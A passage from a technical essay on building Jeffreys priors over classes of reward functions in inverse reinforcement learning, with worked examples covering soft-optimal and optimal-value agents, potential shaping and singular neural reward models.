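The probabilities sum to one, so the last logarithm is zero and the value is $v$, as required.

We therefore learn nothing about the value function from observing the policy. An agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the value of the states it leads to, and $Q$ adds the two together. Cao and colleagues regard separating them as the basic difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning. Economists had reached a similar result much earlier. As Kang recounts, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that, in models where hidden payoffs make choices look random, two reward functions with the same choice probabilities can differ only by a potential.

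If we set $v = 0$, the formula gives $r = \lambda\log\pi$. Under this reward, immediate payoffs alone explain how often the agent chooses each action, and planning ahead makes no difference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this reward as a starting point for finding the others in the class. Every full-support policy is soft-optimal for a reward of this form, so if we allow any table of rewards, no behaviour in a single environment can count as evidence against the assumption that the agent is soft-optimal.

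### Counting the invisible directions

Suppose an environment has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and every state is reachable. The reward table has $SA$ entries. The policy has $A$ probabilities in each state, which sum to one, so it has $S(A-1)$ free parameters. Cao and colleagues point out that this leaves $SA - S(A-1) = S$ dimensions of reward that the policy does not determine, one for each value $v(s)$.

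Different potentials change the table in different ways, so all $S$ of these dimensions are distinct. If two had the same effect, their difference would equal, in every state, $\gamma$ times its own expected value at the next step. This is impossible in the state where the difference is largest in magnitude, unless the difference is zero everywhere.

The Fisher matrix on the full table therefore has $SA$ rows but a rank of only $S(A-1)$, where the rank is the number of independent directions in which a step has positive length. Because the rank is less than $SA$, the determinant is always zero. A grid with 100 squares and four moves has 400 reward parameters, with 300 visible dimensions and 100 invisible ones. If the agent can never reach ten of the squares, those squares contribute no visible dimensions, leaving 270. If we write the rewards as $r(s,a,s')$, with an entry for every possible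 next square, there are 40,000 parameters but still at most 300 visible dimensions.

A known deadline changes the count only if we also restrict the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) covers the case in which rewards may differ at each of $T$ steps. This gives $T$ times as many parameters and $T$ times as many free values, so the invisible share stays the same. If the reward must be the same at every step, the agent's choices under a deadline can reveal much more about it. At the last step there is no future to plan for, so the choices depend only on immediate rewards, and comparing them with earlier choices helps to separate the two parts of $Q$. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this recovers the reward. Even then, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices when all runs have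 the same length, so the determinant is still zero.

### A house and a garden

A two-state example shows how different two rewards in the same class can look. At each step, an agent is in a house or its garden and chooses where to be next. Let $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. The *place reward* gives 1 for each step that the agent begins in the garden. The *crossing reward* gives 1 for going out to the garden, −1 for going back in, and 0 for staying put. The *log-policy reward* is the one in the class for which the agent doesn't need to plan ahead.

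| | Place reward | Crossing reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the house | 0 | 0 | −0.97 |
| Go to the garden | 0 | 1 | −0.47 |
| Stay in the garden | 1 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Go to the house | 1 | −1 | −0.97 |
| Soft value of the house | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0 |
| Soft value of the garden | 2.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Under the place reward, the agent has the same options in both states but receives 1 more when it starts in the garden, so the soft values differ by 1. Choosing the garden as the next state is therefore worth $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ more than choosing the house. From either state, the agent picks the garden with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 62%.

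Under the crossing reward, an agent in the house gets $1 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 1.47$ from going out and $0.5 \times 1.95 = 0.97$ from staying in. An agent in the garden gets $0.47$ from staying and $-1 + 0.97 = -0.03$ from leaving. The gap is 0.5 in both cases, so the agent again chooses the garden with probability 62%. The potential that turns the place reward into the crossing reward is 2 in the garden and 0 in the house.

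The place reward describes an agent that enjoys being in the garden. The crossing reward describes one that enjoys going out, dislikes going in, and gets nothing from the garden itself. No amount of watching the agent in this environment can distinguish the two rewards, although watching it in another environment might.

Every invisible direction changes more than one of the four entries. If we start from the place reward and raise only the reward for staying in the garden by 0.1, the log-odds of choosing the garden rise by about 0.03 in the house and 0.13 in the garden. But if we raise the reward for going to the garden by 0.1, lower the reward for staying there by 0.1, and lower the reward for going to the house by 0.2, the effects cancel exactly. The diagonal of the Fisher matrix has no zeros, so we can't find this direction by looking for them there.

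The ambiguity does no harm if we only want to compare policies in the same environment. Potential shaping changes the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same. From the garden, staying for ever is worth 2 and leaving for good is worth 1 under the place reward, compared with 0 and −1 under the crossing reward. The difference is 1 in both cases, and also under the log-policy reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a general proof and concludes that exact rewards matter only for other questions, such as what the agent would do if the environment changed.

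### Why the invisible directions can be removed

For rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the kernel of the Fisher matrix, the set of steps with length zero, is the same at every value of the weights. This includes the full table of rewards, where each entry has its own weight. A zero determinant is therefore easier to repair than it would be if the kernel varied from one reward to another.

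A change $\delta$ in the weights has length zero when the reward $\delta^{\top}\phi$ gives zero advantage at every state and action that the agent reaches. Each immediate reward then equals the value of the current state minus the expected value of the next, discounted if the agent discounts, so $\delta^{\top}\phi$ is a potential-shaping reward on everything the agent can reach. Shaping rewards have zero advantage under every policy, and all soft-optimal agents can reach the same states and actions. Therefore, if $\delta$ has length zero at one value of the weights, it has length zero at all of them.

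They also prove that two sets of weights produce the same distribution of runs exactly when their difference lies in the kernel. Moving the weights any distance along a kernel direction therefore leaves the distribution unchanged. In other statistical models, by contrast, a parameter can have zero Fisher information at a point and still affect the data if we move it far enough.

We can see this in the house and garden by making the reward $\theta_1$ times the place reward plus $\theta_2$ times the crossing reward. The log-odds of choosing the garden are $(\theta_1+\theta_2)/2$, and the Fisher matrix for $T$ choices is

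$$F = \frac{T\,p(1-p)}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing the garden. When $\theta_1+\theta_2$ goes from 0 to 8, every entry shrinks by a factor of about 14. However, raising $\theta_1$ and lowering $\theta_2$ by the same amount has length zero throughout. The behaviour classes are parallel lines on which $\theta_1+\theta_2$ is constant.

In higher dimensions the classes are parallel planes or their equivalents. We can choose one set of coordinates for the whole space so that some run along the classes and the rest run across them. Dropping the coordinates that run along the classes leaves the quotient space, in which each point is a behaviour class and every direction has positive length. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their error bounds extend to this space when some directions are invisible.

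### Rewards computed by a neural network

This tidy structure depends on the reward being linear in its parameters. Suppose instead that a neural network with weights $w$ computes the reward, and let $J(w)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the reward table with respect to the weights. The chain rule gives

$$F_w = J(w)^{\top}F_r\,J(w),$$

where $F_r$ is the Fisher matrix on the table. Although the kernel of $F_r$ is constant, $J(w)$ changes from point to point, and both the rank and the kernel of $F_w$ can change with it.

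A tiny network assigns the reward $w_1\tanh(w_2x)$ to taking $x$ coins. The agent chooses between one coin and nothing, and separately between two coins and nothing. At most values of the weights, both weights affect these choices, and the Fisher matrix has its full rank of two. But if $w_1=0$, the reward is zero whatever $w_2$ is, so $w_2$ has no effect on the choices. Likewise, $w_1$ has no effect if $w_2=0$. These two lines form a cross in the plane of weights. The agent is indifferent to coins on both lines, and the determinant of the Fisher matrix is zero there, so the Jeffreys density is too. Near the centre of the cross, the density is approximately proportional to $|w_1|\,|w_2|^3$, so halving $w_2$ cuts it to about an eighth.

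If we draw both weights uniformly between −1 and 1, the reward for one coin is smaller than 0.01 in magnitude about 5.8% of the time. Under the Jeffreys prior on the same square, with $\lambda = 1$, this happens about 0.04% of the time. The probability is lower because a large area of weights produces almost the same near-indifferent behaviour, and the Jeffreys prior assigns probability according to the variety of behaviour, not the area of weights.

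Statisticians call models like this one singular. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) reviews the theory of singular models, which include neural networks and mixture models. A central quantity is the prior probability of parameters whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is below a small number $\varepsilon$. Up to logarithmic factors, this probability shrinks as $\varepsilon^{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is called the real log canonical threshold. In a regular model with $d$ parameters and a positive prior density at the truth, $\kappa = d/2$. At a singular point where the divergence has no second-order terms, a positive density gives a smaller $\kappa$, because an unusually large set of parameters lies close to the truth. The Jeffreys density is zero at singularities, and Watanabe notes that $\kappa$ is at least $d/2$ under the Jeffreys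 prior.

The coin network is consistent with this. If the agent really is indifferent, the divergence near the centre of the cross is proportional to $w_1^2w_2^2$. Watanabe's formula then gives $\kappa=1/2$ for the uniform prior and $\kappa=1$ for the Jeffreys prior, which equals $d/2$.

The exponent determines how well a model predicts data before it is fitted. According to *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013), the log-probability that a model assigns to $n$ observations falls short of its best fit by about $\kappa\log n$, with a smaller correction in $\log\log n$. For 1,000 observations of the indifferent agent, ignoring terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows, the shortfall is about 1.5 under the uniform prior and 6.9 under the Jeffreys prior. A singular model with a positive prior on its weights is biased towards simple behaviour, and the Jeffreys prior removes that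 bias. This is a defect to anyone who thinks simple goals are more likely, but it is what we should want if the aim is a prior that does not depend on how a network encodes its rewards.

Larger networks have a more basic problem. The rank of $F_w$ can't exceed the rank of $F_r$, so on the grid with 100 squares and four moves it is at most 300, even if the network has a million weights. With more than 300 weights, the determinant of $F_w$ is zero everywhere, as it was for the full table. Unlike the table's kernel, this one can vary from point to point, and when it does, no single linear change of coordinates removes it. It is much easier to define the prior on the reward table, where the kernel is constant, than on the weights.

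## The Jeffreys prior over classes of rewards with the same behaviour

The Fisher determinant is zero everywhere on the full table of rewards, so we have to build the Jeffreys prior on the quotient space, where each point is a class of rewards with the same behaviour.

### Removing the invisible directions

Choose linear coordinates $(u,v)$ for the reward weights so that changing $v$ keeps a reward in its class and changing $u$ moves it to another. Behaviour depends only on $u$, so the Fisher matrix has one non-zero block, and the prior on classes uses the determinant of that block:

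$$F = \begin{pmatrix} F_u(u) & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad p(u)\propto\sqrt{\det F_u(u)}.$$

Someone else may choose other linear coordinates across the classes, with $u = Mu'$ for a fixed invertible matrix $M$. By the chain rule,

$$\sqrt{\det F_{u'}} = \lvert\det M\rvert\,\sqrt{\det F_u}.$$

The extra factor is the same for every reward, so both people end up with the same distribution.

As a shortcut, we can avoid choosing $u$ and $v$ by taking the square root of the product of the full matrix's non-zero eigenvalues. In the house and garden, where the reward is $\theta_1$ times the place reward plus $\theta_2$ times the crossing reward, the only non-zero eigenvalue is $2 \times Tp(1-p)/4$. If we measure $\theta_2$ in units ten times as large, the 2 becomes 101 at every point, so the prior on classes is unchanged.

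The shortcut works because the kernel is the same everywhere and the change of coordinates is linear. It fails for curved changes of coordinates. Take a single choice between two actions with positive rewards, and suppose someone describes the rewards by their logarithms. The non-zero eigenvalue is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda^2}\left(r_1^2+r_2^2\right).$$

The rewards $(1,2)$ and $(11,12)$ lead to identical choices, but the shortcut gives the second pair a density 7.3 times as high. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) describes the same problem in neural networks with more weights than they need, where two settings of the weights can be at distance zero from each other and still have different metrics. One remedy it discusses is to collapse all equivalent settings into one point.

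After we collapse the classes, the Fisher matrix on them has full rank, so the ordinary invariance argument holds and we can use any smooth coordinates, curved or not. Collapsing the classes also restores the condition that Jermyn needs for pulling back a metric, which the full reward table violates. A model can be singular in its original parameters but regular on its classes. *Information geometry of emergent symmetry quotients and their weak unfoldings* (2026) studies models where this happens only in a limit, as a symmetry appears that was absent from the full experiment, whereas for rewards the symmetry is present from the start.

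### The prior as a density on policies

If the reward table is unrestricted, the policy is the most convenient coordinate on the classes. Suppose the agent acts for $T$ steps, has $A$ actions in every state, and may have different rewards at different steps. Its policy $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ can then also differ between steps.

Let $d_t(s)$ be the visitation probability, the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$. The divergence between the runs of two policies is a weighted sum of the divergences between their choices:

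$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\pi}\,\|\,P_{\pi'}\right) = \sum_{t,s} d_t(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_t(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'_t(\cdot\mid s)\right).$$

For two policies that are close together, this means that the Fisher matrix splits into separate blocks, one for each time and state. Each block is $d_t(s)$ times the Fisher matrix of a single choice among $A$ actions. That matrix has $A-1$ rows, because the probabilities sum to one, and its determinant is $1/\prod_a \pi_t(a\mid s)$. Multiplying it by $d_t(s)$ multiplies the determinant by $d_t(s)^{A-1}$. Taking the square root and multiplying the blocks together gives

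$$p(\pi) \;\propto\; \prod_{t,s}\; d_t(s)^{(A-1)/2}\,\prod_a \pi_t(a\mid s)^{-1/2}.$$

The product covers only states that the agent can reach at time $t$. If the policy must be the same at every step, as it is for an agent with an infinite planning horizon, each state has one block, and the expected number of visits to that state during the $T$ observed steps replaces $d_t(s)$.

The action probabilities have a negative exponent in the formula, so the density rises as a choice becomes more certain. But the density falls when the policy makes some reachable state rare, because the visitation probabilities have a positive exponent.

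A close precedent in statistics is the volume element that Rodriguez derives in *Entropic Priors for Discrete Probabilistic Networks and for Mixtures of Gaussians Models* for any network of discrete variables in which each variable depends on its "parents". In it, the probability that the parents take a given combination of values is raised to the same power, half the number of free probabilities. An agent's run is such a network, with the state as the parent of the action. The only difference is that the observer already knows the transition probabilities, so they are not parameters and add no blocks.

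According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Kakade introduced this metric to reinforcement learning in 2001 to make training steps independent of how a policy is parameterised. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) compares it with a later proposal by Morimura and colleagues, who used the Fisher information of the joint distribution of states and actions, which adds a term for the information in the states. Their metric would suit an observer who sees the agent at only one moment, because the agent's state at that moment is evidence about its earlier choices. An observer who sees the whole run has already seen those choices, so the extra term would count them twice.

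The total mass of the prior is finite. Since $d_t(s)$ is never more than 1, leaving it out can only increase the density. What remains is a separate integral for each time and state, and each one has a known value:

$$\int \prod_{a} \pi_t(a\mid s)^{-1/2}\, d\pi_t(\cdot\mid s) = \frac{\Gamma(1/2)^A}{\Gamma(A/2)}.$$

This is about 3.14 for two actions and 9.87 for four. The total is at most the product of these numbers, so we can normalise the prior without bounding the rewards. A flat prior on the table of rewards would need such a bound.

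Watching more runs doesn't change the prior, because independent repetitions multiply the volume by the same factor everywhere and normalising removes that factor (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2018, *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*). Longer runs can change the prior, because they can add new states and change how often the agent visits the old ones.

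### A single choice

For one choice between two actions, the formula reduces to the arcsine law from the coin example, with density $1/(\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)})$ in the probability $p$ of the first action. (Here $\pi$ is the number.) To express it in terms of the reward gap $\Delta$, we can use the Fisher information $p(1-p)/\lambda^2$ and the total length $\pi$ found earlier:

$$p(\Delta) = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\pi\lambda} = \frac{1}{2\pi\lambda}\,\operatorname{sech}\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\lambda}\right).$$

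The hyperbolic secant, $\operatorname{sech}$, is a bell-shaped function with exponential tails, so very large gaps are rare. The prior puts only about 2% of its probability on gaps larger than $8\lambda$ in absolute value.

| Probability of the first action | Size of the reward gap | Probability under the Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Between 45% and 55% | Below $0.2\lambda$ | 6% |
| Between 27% and 73% | Below $\lambda$ | 31% |
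| Below 10% or above 90% | Above $2.2\lambda$ | 41% |
| Below 5% or above 95% | Above $2.9\lambda$ | 29% |
| Below 1% or above 99% | Above $4.6\lambda$ | 13% |

The height of this prior's density at a single goal depends on the choice of coordinate, so the prior gives meaningful probabilities to sets of goals but doesn't pick out a most likely goal. The density in $\Delta$ is highest at zero, where the agent is indifferent. The density in $p$ describes the same distribution, but it is lowest at one half, where the agent is indifferent, and grows without limit towards 0 and 1, where the agent is fully decided. The two differ because the nearly deterministic policies cover an infinite range of $\Delta$ but only two short intervals of $p$, so their probability is spread thinly in $\Delta$ and concentrated in $p$. Jermyn gives a simple example of the same effect, in which a round Gaussian in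 the plane has its highest density at the centre in Cartesian coordinates, but at a positive distance from the centre in polar coordinates.

With more than two actions, the single-choice prior is a Dirichlet distribution, the standard family for probabilities that sum to one, with every parameter equal to ½. As the number of actions grows, the prior gives less weight to agents that almost always choose the same action. The probability that an agent takes some action over 90% of the time is 41% with two actions but 5.5% with four. In the simulations in *Choosing priors for logit choice models*, by contrast, choosers with four options put nearly all their probability on one option once the random utilities were spread widely enough.

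Compared with a flat prior on $p$, the Jeffreys prior still gives more weight to skewed choices. In *Exploring the Robustness of Bayesian and Information-Theoretic Methods for Predictive Inference*, Kontkanen, Myllymäki and colleagues (1999) give some evidence on when this helps. They compared the two priors on artificial data, using a simple network with one root variable and a set of variables that depend on it. They fitted the network to 30 examples at a time and scored its predictions on new ones, in 210 pairs of training and test sets. The Jeffreys prior predicted better when the data were regular, with some outcomes much more common than others, and the flat prior did somewhat better when they were irregular. However, they judged regularity indirectly, by how easy the data were to predict. A competent agent's choices would probably be regular in this sense, which favours the Jeffreys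 prior, but the experiment involved no agents.

### Keeping options open

The visitation probabilities have no effect when there is only one choice, because the agent always faces it, but they matter a great deal when one choice leads to others.

Suppose an agent first chooses between action $a$, which it takes with probability $p$, and action $b$, which ends the run. Action $a$ leads through $n$ further choices, one after another, each between two actions. The agent faces all $n$ of them whenever it takes $a$, so each has visitation probability $p$ and contributes a factor of $p^{1/2}$. If $q_i$ is the probability of the first action in the $i$-th later choice, the density is

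$$p^{n/2}\cdot p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}\cdot\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{-1/2}(1-q_i)^{-1/2}.$$

The later choices are therefore independent of $p$ and each follows the arcsine law. The first choice follows a Beta distribution, which is the two-action case of the Dirichlet:

$$p \sim \mathrm{Beta}\left(\frac{n+1}{2},\frac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[p] = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

| Further choices after $a$ | Average probability of $a$ | Chance that the agent takes $a$ over 90% of the time | Chance that it takes $b$ more often than $a$ |
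|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 32% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 46% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 71% | 0.7% |

With ten further choices, the prior implies that the agent almost certainly prefers to keep going, although we haven't said what any of the choices are for.

*Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* derives the Jeffreys prior by giving equal weight to behaviours that an observer can tell apart. Suppose we watch 100 runs. If the agent takes $a$ 90% of the time, we see each later choice about 90 times. If it takes $a$ 10% of the time, we see each one about ten times, and our estimates of the later probabilities are three times less precise. For each later choice, the first agent therefore has three times as many distinguishable ways to behave. With ten later choices, it has $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times as many. An agent that nearly always stops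 instead of taking $a$ could have any policy for the later choices, but an observer would hardly ever see it, so the prior treats nearly all of those policies as one.

In the earlier example of the fork, the agent can stop or go on to a room with a coin, so $n = 1$. The average probability of going on is 2/3, and the three possible runs (stopping, taking the coin, leaving it) each have an average probability of 1/3. A soft-optimal agent with no reward has the same probabilities here, but the prior doesn't simply reproduce that agent's preference for entropy. With ten later choices, that agent would go on with probability 1,024/1,025, while the average under the prior is 11/12.

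A similar calculation works for any tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way. Each free probability beyond an action adds ½ to that action's parameter in the Dirichlet distribution. Suppose the agent makes five binary choices in a row in such an environment. Either action at the first step has 15 choice points beyond it, so the first choice follows $\mathrm{Beta}(8,8)$, which is concentrated around one half. The chance that the agent takes one action over 90% of the time is about 0.007% at the first step and 41% at the last. Under this prior, agents therefore tend to be undecided early and decisive late. Rodriguez finds the same pattern in networks with a single root, where the exponents on the root's probabilities grow with the number of parameters below it. There the parameters are spread evenly over the root's values, so the effect only makes the root more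 balanced. An agent's options usually differ in how many free probabilities lie beyond them, and then the effect favours the option with more of them.

This resembles the claim that most goals lead an agent to keep its options open, which Turner and colleagues supported by counting permutations of rewards. The prior is not further evidence for that claim, because the preference for $a$ follows from the number of later choices and the decision to weight distinguishable behaviours equally. Someone who doubts that real goals lead agents to keep their options open has no reason to accept that weighting.

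### Rewards as labels

The tabular formula contains policies and visitation probabilities but no rewards or temperature, because the reward table is unrestricted. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that each policy that always gives every action a positive probability corresponds to exactly one behaviour class, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the same for a finite number of steps.

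So the prior on classes is just the Jeffreys prior on policies, which we could derive without mentioning rewards. Attaching a reward to each policy afterwards doesn't change the probability of any behaviour, and neither does doubling $\lambda$, which doubles all the reward gaps. This is a bit disappointing for a prior over goals. Each behaviour has exactly one class of rewards, and the formula ignores what those rewards are like, so the prior can't make a behaviour more likely on the grounds that many simple or natural goals would produce it.

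Goals start to matter when we restrict the reward class. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions that an advantage of modelling rewards instead of policies is being able to build in structure, such as dependence on only a few features. With such a restriction, most policies are no longer soft-optimal for any reward in the class. The policies that remain form a curve or surface in the space of policies, and the Jeffreys prior measures length or area along it.

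We can see the difference at the fork. Suppose, as in the original example, that only the coin carries a reward, $\theta$. A soft-optimal agent takes the coin with probability

$$c = \frac{e^{\theta/\lambda}}{2+e^{\theta/\lambda}},$$

and divides the remaining probability equally between stopping and leaving the coin. The Fisher information about $\theta$ is $c(1-c)/\lambda^2$, so $c$ follows the arcsine law. The agent goes on with probability $(1+c)/2$, which is 3/4 on average.

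| | Any rewards | Only the coin matters |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters in the policy | 2 | 1 |
| Average probability of going on | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Chance that the agent stops more often than it goes on | 29% | 0% |

An agent that only cares about the coin never stops more than half the time, however much it dislikes coins, because it can always go on and leave the coin where it is. The unrestricted prior gives 29% probability to agents that stop more than half the time. Removing the policies off the curve from the unrestricted prior also doesn't give the restricted prior, because the curve has zero area and so has probability zero under the unrestricted prior.

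The restricted prior does distinguish between goals, giving a probability of 61% to $\theta > 0$, meaning that the agent likes coins, and 39% to $\theta < 0$. Liking coins gets more probability because an indifferent agent takes the coin in only a third of its runs. This leaves more room for an agent to take the coin more often than to take it less often, and the prior divides its probability according to that room. The 61% comes from the layout of the fork and the decision to allow only one feature, so it may not be a sensible starting belief about an actual agent.

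Another way to bring in goals is to keep the full reward table and add a guess. Rodriguez derives a family of priors that multiply the Jeffreys density by a penalty for departing from a guessed distribution of the data. If the guess is the behaviour $P_0$ of a soft-optimal agent with some particular reward, the prior becomes

$$p(\pi)\;\propto\;\sqrt{\det F(\pi)}\;\exp\left(-\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_\pi\,\|\,P_0\right)\right),$$

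where $\alpha$ acts as a number of imaginary runs that support the guess. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the Jeffreys prior. The regret identity gives the penalty a direct meaning, because $\lambda$ times the divergence is what an agent with the guessed reward would lose by following $\pi$. With $\alpha = 5$, a policy that would cost such an agent $\lambda$ has its density cut by a factor of about 150. The guess itself has to come from outside the metric, for instance from knowledge of the agent's training.

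## How the prior changes with the model of the agent

On the full table of rewards, the Jeffreys prior is a prior on policies. The reward we attach to each policy depends on our model of the agent. So far we have assumed a soft-optimal agent with a known temperature.

### Temperature

If we divide the soft-optimal agent's equations by the temperature $\lambda$, rewards and values appear only as $r/\lambda$, $Q/\lambda$ and $V/\lambda$, so doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged. For a single choice between two actions, the Jeffreys prior on the reward gap $\Delta$ has a fixed shape and a width proportional to $\lambda$. The probability that the gap exceeds 5 units in either direction is 10% if $\lambda = 1$ and 84% if $\lambda = 10$.

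Suppose we don't know $\lambda$ and treat it as a second parameter. The Fisher matrix for $(\Delta, \lambda)$ is

$$F = \frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda^2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\Delta/\lambda\\ -\Delta/\lambda & \Delta^2/\lambda^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Fisher information matrix for $\Delta$ and $\lambda$ has determinant zero, because scaling both by the same factor doesn't change behaviour. The direction of this scaling points away from the origin, so it varies from point to point, unlike the directions that come from potential shaping. In the coordinates $\Delta/\lambda$ and $\lambda$, it is the same everywhere, and dropping $\lambda$ leaves the same prior on $\Delta/\lambda$ as before. An unknown temperature therefore doesn't change the prior on behaviour, but a prior on $\Delta$ itself needs a distribution for $\lambda$, which can't be learned by observing the agent.

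This assumes we can scale all the rewards together. If we already know that a coin is worth one unit to the agent, we can infer $\lambda$ from how often it takes a coin over nothing, and the extra invisible direction disappears.

A wrong guess about the temperature is harmless if we only want to rank policies. An observer who assumes twice the true $\lambda$ infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, and these rank the policies in the same order. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that this holds for both common types of Boltzmann-rational agent, and that temperature is the only thing an observer can get wrong and still be sure of the order.

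### Two kinds of noisy agent

Let us call the other common type, which applies the Boltzmann formula to $Q^*$, the optimal-value agent.

On the full table, this agent too can have any policy that gives every action positive probability. As Skalse and Abate point out, every such policy is the softmax of some $Q$-function, and every $Q$-function comes from some reward. To find the reward, pick any function $v$ as the optimal value of each state. The most likely action must have $Q^*(s,a) = v(s)$, and the Boltzmann formula fixes how far the other actions fall below it. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state gives

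$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_b \pi(b\mid s)} + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[v(s')\right].$$

Cao and colleagues' formula for the soft-optimal agent is the same except that it lacks the maximum. The optimal-value agent's reward in state $s$ is therefore larger by $\lambda\log\left(1/\max_b\pi(b\mid s)\right)$, whatever action it takes. This bonus is close to zero where the agent almost always picks the same action, and it reaches $\lambda\log A$ where the agent picks uniformly at random among $A$ actions. A soft-optimal agent values open choices for their own sake. If we model an agent with the same policy as an optimal-value agent, we have to explain its visits to states with open choices by the rewards there.

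The fork with the coin shows the difference. Suppose the agent goes on to the room two thirds of the time and takes the coin half the time when it gets there. If the agent is soft-optimal, all three runs give it the same reward, but if it is an optimal-value agent, going on must be worth $0.69\lambda$ more than stopping.

The Jeffreys prior on behaviour is the same under both models, but the resulting probabilities of goals differ. A soft-optimal agent in this environment is more likely to produce a run the higher its reward. The prior treats the three runs symmetrically, so stopping is the most rewarding run with probability 1/3. An optimal-value agent prefers stopping exactly when it stops more than half the time, which has probability 29% under the same prior.

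When we restrict the rewards, even the prior on behaviour changes. Suppose that only the coin carries a reward, $\theta$. An optimal-value agent that dislikes coins plans to leave the coin, so it expects nothing from the room and goes on exactly half the time. If it likes coins, the room is worth $\theta$ to it, and it goes on with the same probability as it takes the coin once it is there. Writing $p$ for the probability of going on and $q$ for the probability of then taking the coin, we get a different curve of policies from each model:

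$$p = \frac{1}{2-q}\ \text{ (soft-optimal)}, \qquad p = \max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\, q\right)\ \text{ (optimal-value)}.$$

| Only the coin matters | Soft-optimal | Optimal-value |
|---|---|---|
| How often an indifferent agent goes on | 67% | 50% |
| Average probability of going on under the prior | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Chance under the prior that the agent likes coins | 61% | 66% |

The optimal-value curve has a kink at $\theta = 0$, where the best action changes. The Fisher information jumps there from $\tfrac{1}{8}$ to $\tfrac{3}{8}$, in units of $1/\lambda^2$. The kink doesn't affect the prior, since a single point has no length.

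The two curves share no policy except in the limits where the agent never or always takes the coin. So if we are sure that only the coin matters, we could tell which model is wrong given enough data. We could not tell with the full table, however much data we had, because each model can account for every policy.

### Agents that never make mistakes

A perfectly optimal agent is the simplest model to state, and the Jeffreys prior does not exist for it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. The condition is that no single deviation helps:

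$$Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q^{\pi}(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

For a fixed policy, $Q^{\pi}$ is linear in the reward, so each inequality restricts the reward to one side of a hyperplane through the origin, and together the inequalities define a cone. Inside the cone, behaviour is constant, so the Fisher information is zero. On the border, two actions tie and the policy jumps, so the log-probability has no derivative. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, define the Jeffreys prior only where the derivatives in the Fisher matrix exist. For an optimal agent, the Jeffreys density is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined on the borders.

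Letting a noisy agent's $\lambda$ go to zero does not get around this, because the prior on reward gaps narrows along with $\lambda$. At every temperature, the prior describes agents that often choose worse actions under their own reward functions.

Another option is to put the prior on behaviours instead of rewards, since a finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies. Bernardo's reference prior, which maximises the information we expect to gain from unlimited data, is then uniform over the behaviours that data can distinguish. If the environment has no randomness, for example, one run reveals which behaviour the agent has. The information we expect to gain therefore equals the entropy of the prior, which is greatest when all the behaviours are equally probable.

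A uniform prior depends on what it is uniform over. Write $a$ for going on and $b$ for stopping, and let $c$ and $d$ be the two actions in the room. An observer can distinguish three runs, two of which begin with $a$. There are four complete policies, because a policy also specifies what an agent that stops would have done in the room, and two of them begin with $a$. We can also draw rewards at random and ask what the optimal agent would do.

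| How we assign probability | Chance that $a$ is optimal |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for the three distinguishable runs | 67% |
| Equal weight for the four deterministic policies | 50% |
| Independent rewards from one continuous distribution for the three outcomes | 67% |
| Independent standard normal rewards for the four actions | 63% |
| Jeffreys prior, soft-optimal agent at any temperature | 67% |
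| Jeffreys prior, optimal-value agent at any temperature | 71% |

Turner and colleagues' method of shuffling rewards among outcomes also gives 67%, because if the three outcomes have different values, four of the six shuffles put the best one beyond $a$. The rows with 67% all treat the three runs symmetrically, so I wouldn't read much into their agreement.

The gap between counting runs and counting policies grows quickly with the number of choices that follow $a$. If $a$ leads through ten binary choices, 1,024 of the 1,025 runs (99.9%) begin with $a$, but still only half of the policies do. Whether "most goals" lead an optimal agent to keep going depends here on whether we count what the agent would have done in rooms it never enters.

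Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2012), in *Objective Priors for Discrete Parameter Spaces*, call a constant prior on a discrete parameter questionable when the problem has certain kinds of structure. They propose embedding the discrete problem in a continuous one that preserves the structure, and using the reference prior there. Giving an optimal agent a temperature is a natural way to do this. However, the structure of the environment does not determine how an optimal agent would begin to make mistakes, and the two such embeddings in the table, which use the Jeffreys prior instead of the reference prior, give different results (67% and 71%).

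### When the agent might be minimising

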